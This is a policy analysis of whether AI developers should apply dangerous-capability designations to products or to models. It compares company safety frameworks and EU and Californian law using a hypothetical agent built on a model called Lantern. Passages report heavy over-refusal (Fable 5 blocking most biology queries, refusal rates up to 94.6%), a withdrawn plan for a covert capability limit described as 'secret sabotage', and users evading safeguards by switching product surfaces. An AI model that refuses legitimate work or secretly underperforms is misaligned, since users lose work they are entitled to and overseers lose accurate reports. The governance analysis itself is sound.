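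The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level has to be at least as large as the gain that a better harness might bring in the meantime. Suppose Harrow copied this design, with an alert threshold of 50 and a critical level of 60, and tested Lantern in a simple browsing harness. Lantern would score 45, triggering no alert, and then reach 65 in the better agent. Harrow would have needed an alert threshold of 45 or lower to catch it, but a threshold that low would also flag many harmless models. Under version 2.0, Google could test more often or move the threshold if progress made its margin too small. That is sensible, but it depends on Google noticing progress in harnesses as well as in models.

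Under version 3, Google's commitment to reassess a model ends when it retires the model or releases a more capable one. Google presumably treats the newer model's results as an upper limit for the older one. That works if the newer model falls below the threshold with a good harness, since the older one probably would too. But if the newer model reaches the threshold, its result doesn't show whether the older one does. A company could then build a cheap agent on the older model after its duty to reassess that model had ended.

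Google's Frontier Safety Framework allows product-level safeguards. Under version 2.0, Google tailored its protections to "each risk and use case", and a governance body had to approve the safety argument before general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level (CCL). That requirement would not cover a small trial with selected customers.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

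In 2025 Anthropic gave a derived model the same protection level as its parent. If Harrow followed that approach and had already designated Lantern, the agent would have to meet the same standard from its first day, without any reassessment.

For a model it had already cleared, Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required a new full assessment once the model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model met this standard if it made a large enough jump on automated tests in risky subjects, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and improved elicitation had accumulated. A better harness is a form of elicitation, so it counted towards the six months but did not trigger an assessment by itself. Harrow would be due for an assessment under this rule because Lantern has been on sale for six months. If it had launched the agent in the second month, it could probably have gone ahead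 without one, unless it ran the automated tests in the new harness and saw a large enough jump.

A time limit of this kind is crude, but it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. It is the only rule in the three companies' 2025 texts that would eventually require retesting a cleared model after a series of elicitation gains that were each too small to attract attention.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework gave the overall argument about risk priority over fixed controls. By then the company was using automated comparisons with Claude Opus 4 to decide which models needed ASL-3. A small model such as Haiku 4.5 could therefore stay at ASL-2 after gaining a much better harness, unless Anthropic repeated the comparison inside that harness. Anthropic's Risk Reports could also catch the change, because they cover how people reach the models as well as the models themselves. One report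 disclosed the contractor platforms that had run without biological classifiers. A new agent would probably appear in the next report, possibly months after its launch.

### Laws in the EU, California and New York

The EU AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as a user interface. Under this distinction, Lantern is a model and Harrow's agent is a system built on it. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice concerns general-purpose models with "systemic risk", so whether its duties apply depends on the model.

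OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets the EU code and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied the relevant parts of that framework to its legal duties.

Unlike OpenAI's own framework, the laws use training compute thresholds to help decide which models they cover. A harness adds no training compute, so a smaller model that starts outside the laws' scope will stay outside it, however capable an agent someone builds on it.

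For models that the EU rules cover, a change to a product can lead to a new risk assessment, even though the Act distinguishes between models and systems. OpenAI must keep a report on each of these models, explaining why it considers the systemic risks acceptable. It says it will reassess the risks, and update the report as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and a case in which the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk", which can happen without retraining. If Harrow were in OpenAI's position, adding a browser and a terminal would require a new assessment once Harrow had reason to think that they materially increased the risk.

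OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. Between full assessments it "may" run lighter tests, for example if it has reason to believe a model's risk has changed. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation might stop holding. A developer could list new tools among these conditions. This would make a vague duty specific, because anyone who added a terminal would know in advance that the old explanation no longer held.

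The laws also set a lower threshold for harm than OpenAI does. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, systemic risk includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That is far less harm than the Preparedness Framework counts as severe. But OpenAI's legal risk tiers for weapons and hacking largely repeat the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, so the lower threshold for harm has not lowered the level of capability at which products need strong safeguards.

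California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Harrow changed the product but not the model, so on the most natural reading it does not have to publish a new report. OpenAI does not define a substantial modification in its legal framework, and it promises to update reports only for models subject to the EU Act.

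California also requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish. OpenAI has put forward its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, which lacks the Preparedness Framework's clause on agentic systems and "significant new features". A claim that OpenAI launched an agent without a proper assessment would therefore probably be harder to support under California law than under OpenAI's voluntary rules.

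New York has its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, but OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names only the Californian and European rules.

### One case, six answers

In the table, the developer has already released the model, has not designated it, and now adds a browser and a terminal without retraining.

| Text | What the developer assesses | Does a new assessment follow? | Wording that decides it |
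|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A deployment | Yes, if a threshold is plausibly within reach and the old reports no longer fit | "significant new features" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0, February 2025 | Its most powerful models, at intervals | Not because of the tools, though the next regular test may include them | "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" |
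| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | A new model, then later versions of it | Only if the company treats the agent as a more capable version | "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" |
| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | A model | Not immediately, unless automated tests show a large jump | "notably more capable" |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | A model with systemic risk, including how the company uses it | Yes, if the tools materially increase risk | "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" |
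| California's SB 53 | A new or modified frontier model | Probably not | "substantially modified" |

Outsiders would rarely learn that a developer had considered a new assessment and decided against it. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments" and to keep internal records of the reports its advisory panel receives and the panel's decisions. A feature that staff judged too minor to send to the panel might leave no public record. Developers could fix this by publishing a line or two for each new agent, naming the assessment it relies on and the harness used in that assessment.

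### Security of the weights

None of these texts allows a developer to protect model weights less carefully because they also run in a lower-risk product. OpenAI's framework requires security controls for "High capability models", including layered defences, strict limits on who can access the weights, and independent audits. OpenAI's legal framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people for unreleased weights, also without distinguishing between products.

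In version 2.0, Google recommended a security level for each CCL, using a scale from the research organisation RAND, with stronger protection for more capable models. It chose level 2 for its first CBRN level, partly because attackers with few resources are unlikely to manage a theft, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google said it might adjust these levels if a model was not meaningfully different from others already widely available, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweighed the risks. Neither exception concerns the product that contains the model. Google's current framework considers the workflows around models that speed up AI research, but it still applies the security level to the model.

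A designation that names only an agent therefore also covers the underlying model when it comes to protection against theft. If Harrow designated its agent under rules like OpenAI's, Lantern would become a High capability model and its weights would need the full controls, including the copy used for plain chat. Harrow could keep lighter filters on chat, but it could not store that copy on a less secure server.

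The security duty applies only to the designated model, not to its siblings. OpenAI's framework required High security for the model inside ChatGPT agent but not for o3. A thief who stole o3 instead would have had to supply a harness, but would have lost only the small advantage in biology that OpenAI's tests found.

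## Arguments for and against designating products

Company rules and the law leave developers plenty of room to designate a product instead of a model. This section covers three arguments for doing so and four against. Several authors have defended something close to the argument about tools. The other six are built from claims that people made for other purposes, and those people may not accept the conclusions.

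### For: tools change what a user can do

1. Harm comes from what a person can do with a whole system, including its tools, permissions and settings.
2. Tools and settings can change what a person can do while the weights stay the same.
3. A developer should designate whatever determines what a person can do.

Therefore, a developer should designate products.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that people can rarely answer a safety question about a model without specifying the setting it is used in. They give the example of a phishing email, an ordinary email with a link to a malicious web page that the model never sees. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while safety work on frontier AI is usually not tied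 to a specific use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) criticises the EU AI Act on similar grounds, because the Act regulates "models" while systems and agents may be replacing them as sources of risk.

There is also some experimental support for designating products. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an earlier study of 750 tasks in which an agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. But that study measured how safely agents behaved, not how much help they would give an attacker. Astra's scores in two harnesses are better evidence that tools and settings change capability.

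The third premise is the doubtful one, because the weights, which go into every product, also determine what a person can do. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful. Refusal training is an example of a model-level measure.

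The phishing example also counts against the conclusion. The attacker combines the email and the web page outside any product, so a designation on the email-writing product would miss the danger too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where attacks occur, for example in email scanners. A monitor is more useful on an agent than on a chat box because it can track the pages the agent opens and the orders it places. The argument is therefore a good reason to assess each product as a whole, but not to declare the model's weights safe because one product with few tools looks safe.

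### For: safeguards block legitimate work

1. Safeguards strong enough to stop dangerous users also block legitimate ones.
2. Some products give dangerous users much more help than others.
3. A developer should impose this burden only where it prevents enough harm to be worthwhile.

Therefore, a developer should put its strongest safeguards only on the products that give the most dangerous help.

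Plenty of evidence supports the first premise, beginning with the false alarms in the monitors for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more accurate classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), a study by outside testers, reports the resulting refusals on anatomy and pharmacology questions of the kind medical students answer in exams, and on standard cases of inherited metabolic disease.

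*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three, with each set asking for the same kind of work on proteins of increasing biological risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. When a model runs an automated research pipeline, one refusal stops every later step, so a high refusal rate can make a model useless for this work. Models that refused more were not necessarily better at judging risk, since Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the risk levels apart but had only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

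However, a developer can reduce the burden without narrowing the designation. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. But Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, because legitimate work in those fields can look just like an attacker's. Anthropic's example is the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

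In such cases the person asking matters more than the product. That favours different safeguards for different users, which a developer can provide under one designation. The argument for a different designation for each product also depends on the second premise, and there is little evidence for it in the case of ChatGPT agent and o3. Withholding a feature is another way to limit the burden. BGR, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that OpenAI might keep certain features out of ChatGPT models that reached High.

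### For: a limited release tests the safeguards

1. Developers find many of the faults in their safeguards only by running them with real users.
2. Those faults do less damage when fewer people can reach the dangerous capability.
3. Designating one product first limits how many people can reach it.

Therefore, a developer should designate one product, learn from it, and then extend the safeguards.

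The first premise was one of Anthropic's reasons for activating its ASL-3 protections early, but it applied them to a model rather than a single product. Teran also praised OpenAI's plan to keep monitoring ChatGPT agent after launch, arguing that safety is not a one-time achievement.

The third premise fails when the developer also sells a related product with much the same ability. Designating ChatGPT agent limited how many people were under the new safeguards, but not how many could use o3. The argument works only if the developer limits access to the capability itself, not just to the designated product.

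In 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners and released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with new safeguards that block high-risk hacking requests. According to ITPro, Anthropic described Opus 4.7's hacking abilities as less advanced than those of Mythos and had tried to reduce them during training. Anthropic could therefore test the safeguards on a model that would do less damage if they failed.

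The choice of early users also affects what a developer learns from a release. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the company's partners used Mythos Preview at large scale within weeks and worked with others to sort through the flaws the model found. This showed Anthropic how defenders use the model, but trusted defenders have no reason to attack its safeguards, so a public product gives better information about attackers.

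Some lessons from one product also don't apply to others, as OpenAI found when the bans it used for ChatGPT agent did not suit the API. A staged release is still reasonable if the developer sets a date by which it will either extend the safeguards to other products or explain why it won't, since a temporary gap can otherwise become permanent.

### Against: a thief gets everything

1. Whoever copies a model's weights can run them in any harness and with any setting.
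2. A thief who wants to do harm will choose a dangerous combination.
3. A product designation leads the developer to protect only that product.

Therefore, a product designation leaves the theft risk too high.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives reasons to take the second premise seriously. Once someone has worked out a good scaffold, it spreads freely, so the thief does not have to invent one. Some thieves could also add resources that neither the developer nor an ordinary customer has. A government, for example, might combine the weights with unpublished pathogen data or knowledge of undisclosed software flaws. The paper calls this "asset gain" and says its size is very hard to estimate.

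The third premise is mostly false, since the companies' frameworks attach security requirements to the model. The objection is stronger when a company doesn't designate a sibling model with nearly the same ability, because that model's weights may get weaker protection.

A defender of product designations might add that the High threshold in biology concerns novices, who do not steal weights from AI companies. But a skilled thief could publish the weights, and novices could then use them without monitoring. A developer should therefore treat theft as a risk of the model even when the threshold concerns novices.

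### Against: users can switch or rebuild the product

1. Another surface gives nearly the same dangerous help as the designated product.
2. People whom the safeguards stop will move to that surface, or rebuild the product through the API.
3. Safeguards reduce risk only if they stop people from getting the help at all.

Therefore, a designation on one product removes much less risk than it appears to.

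Outsiders can sometimes rebuild a product quickly. After OpenAI released deep research in February 2025, a team at Hugging Face built an open-source version of its agent framework in 24 hours. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* reports that the team had its agent write program code for each action, which cut the number of steps by about 30%. The copy scored 55.15% on GAIA, a test of questions that are hard to answer without tools, and OpenAI's product scored 67.36%, according to *Agents Go Deep*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

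The team did not reproduce OpenAI's training, so the 12-point gap reflects both that training and anything the team missed in a day's work on the harness. The gap was also measured on general research questions, which may be a poor guide to weapons work. Still, a beginner would benefit from how quickly the work was done only if someone published the result, as Hugging Face did.

How much risk remains depends on how many people switch to an unprotected product and how much help they get there. In an invented example, Harrow protects its agent but not its parallel mode, which runs the same weights. Each year 100 people try to get help with a weapon from the agent, and the risk they would create without safeguards is set at 100. The safeguards stop 70 of them. Anyone stopped who moves to the parallel mode gets help that is 90% as useful as the agent's would have been.

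Let s be the share of stopped people who switch, and q the usefulness of the other surface compared with the agent. The risk left is

30 + 70 × s × q.

| Share of stopped people who switch | Risk left if Harrow protects only the agent | Risk left if Harrow protects both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 |
| 40% | 55 | 38 |
| 80% | 80 | 45 |
| 100% | 93 | 49 |

With 40% switching, Harrow's safeguards remove 45 points of risk instead of 70. If everybody switches, they remove only 7. The last column assumes that the safeguards on the parallel mode stop 70% of the people who arrive there. But someone who fails against a filter once would often fail against it again, so protecting both surfaces would probably leave less risk than the table shows.

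The result changes a lot if the other surface is much worse. With q at 0.3, Harrow's remaining risk would be 51 even if everybody switched. Harrow can measure q by running the same tests on both surfaces. It can roughly estimate s by checking how often people it bans from the agent appear on its other surfaces, though it will miss those who open new accounts under false names.

OpenAI's best reply in July 2025 would have been that people who moved to o3 were still monitored. That weakens the objection, though OpenAI's stricter rules did not apply to them there.

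Attackers can also switch to another developer's model. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that matched the larger o3-mini when a new technique gave it more computation to answer with. If attackers can get the same help from a model that anyone can download, protecting all of a company's products achieves less too. The objection is therefore strongest when the alternative is another of the developer's own products, which it could protect at once.

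### Against: developers choose what to test

1. A test result depends on the surface, harness and setting that the testers use.
2. The developer chooses all three.
3. A result above the threshold costs the developer more than a result below it.

Therefore, a developer that may designate products will tend to test versions that stay below the threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the incentive in the third premise. A developer that builds the best hacking system it can and finds that its model is dangerous has to admit that it is releasing a dangerous tool, so it has a reason not to find out. They want outside groups with different incentives to lead this testing. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks and noted that many of the measures in them are voluntary. It also found that companies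 often set risk thresholds implicitly, through choices such as restricting access, rather than basing them on measurable evidence of harm.

The companies' record does not fit the third premise well. OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent as High without proof that it had reached that level, and Teran's praise shows that a designation can improve a company's reputation. In 2026 OpenAI chose a stricter test for GPT-5.5 Instant, using a reasoning setting that its ordinary users could not select.

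But a developer can be cautious about its newest product without looking closely at an older one. OpenAI published no results for o3 inside ChatGPT agent's harness, and no Cyber Range result for GPT-5.4 mini. There is no evidence that it left these out to avoid a designation, and a busy testing team might well have spent its time on the newest model. Either way, outsiders don't have the results.

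Designating models would stop a developer from limiting a finding to one product, but the developer would still choose the harness for the test.

### Against: outsiders cannot tell what is covered

1. People outside a company can check its promises only if they know which surfaces the promises cover.
2. Under a product designation, coverage depends on routing and filter settings that the company may not publish.

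Therefore, outsiders cannot check promises about products.

The trouble researchers had with Fable 5 illustrates the second premise. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* attributes the refusals either to Anthropic's biology classifier acting far outside its stated scope or to another safeguard that Anthropic had not described. The researchers could not tell from the API which was responsible. Anthropic's admission that it had blocked almost all biology makes the first explanation more likely.

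Weidener and colleagues also had to infer where refusals came from. They found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and concluded that the refusals came from the access path more than from the weights. The rates for Anthropic's models also varied by no more than 6.7 points across four versions of the instructions, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models in that check. The inference is reasonable, but Anthropic could have briefly stated the source of the refusals.

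Critics called Anthropic's abandoned plan for a hidden limit on AI research in Fable 5 "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman 2026). In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reposted (Willison 2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and released sooner. Anthropic called the hidden limit "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

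Fable 5 is a weak example for this objection because it was not a case of product designation. Anthropic had assessed the shared weights, and outsiders were still confused about the filters. Poor disclosure is therefore a problem under either approach, though product designations give the company more to disclose. Publishing which safeguards run on each surface would help attackers a little by showing them the weakest surface, but they can also find it by sending the same question to each one, much as these researchers did.

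### Three remedies

The objections suggest three changes to how developers make designations.

| Remedy | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model in its strongest available harness and setting | Computing power, skilled testers, and stricter filters for people who use weaker settings | Better harnesses that appear later, and data or equipment that testers cannot get |
| Designate the model and vary only the safeguards | Vetting users, checking that each surface has the right safeguards, and legitimate users who fail the vetting | Sibling models below the threshold, and vetted users who turn out to be dangerous |
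| Designate the product and publish a reason for each surface left out | Tests on every surface, and some information for attackers | Stolen weights, harnesses that outsiders build, and weak reasons that nobody checks |

METR's evaluation resources support testing a model at its strongest. They include priorities for approximating an agent's full potential and research on how large a "safety margin" developers should add for later improvements. METR presented its example protocol as an early working draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update also says that companies' frameworks commonly include evaluations that aim to draw out a model's full capabilities.

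Goemans and colleagues agree that developers should improve their testing but call the absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". They suggest asking what an attacker with given resources could get from a model in a given time. This is more practical, and it suits thresholds about novices, because a test in an expert's harness may overstate what a beginner could do. It also requires the developer to choose what resources to assume, and the developer should publish that assumption with the result. They recommend reassessing released models when someone finds a new way to enhance them, and watching public leaderboards and code repositories for such methods.

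Varying only the safeguards has the most published support. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) is a high-level proposal to give dual-use answers only to verified users, since the same question may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allow anonymous use of low-risk systems, require registration for research systems, and reserve the most capable systems for vetted organisations, with full logging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a possible review in which applicants would submit a statement of intended use and the developer would decide which uses to allow, much as universities require scientists to submit risky research plans for approval.

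Anthropic already runs a programme of this kind for life scientists, who can get several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Such programmes have drawbacks for both applicants and people who stay on the public version. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, warns that managed access adds administrative work that could slow defenders down, and that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. A small hospital may need security help as much as a bank does but have nobody to complete the application. People on the public version get the stricter filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new cyber classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

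Publishing reasons for exclusions has less direct support. The nearest existing practice is Anthropic's Risk Reports, which Anthropic says quantify risk across all its deployed models. One of the reports lists every Claude model and has a section on protection levels, so outsiders can see which models have which level. But a list of models can still miss a surface, as happened with the contractor platforms.

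Proposals to regulate companies instead of models also lend support to designating products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that regulating frontier AI firms could cover all their models, including those used only internally. Goemans and colleagues suggest that company policies could require an extra review whenever a model gets an extended reasoning setting. Both measures would make it harder for a company to overlook a surface where its models are used, though neither source proposes designating products.

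The remedies would have had different effects on ChatGPT agent and o3. Varying only the safeguards would not have helped, because the two were sibling models and OpenAI could still have designated one and left out the other. Testing o3 in its strongest available harness would have meant trying it with a browser and a terminal, which might have brought it under the designation too. Publishing a reason for each exclusion would have taken OpenAI much less work, since it would only have had to write a paragraph explaining why o3 did not need the designation.
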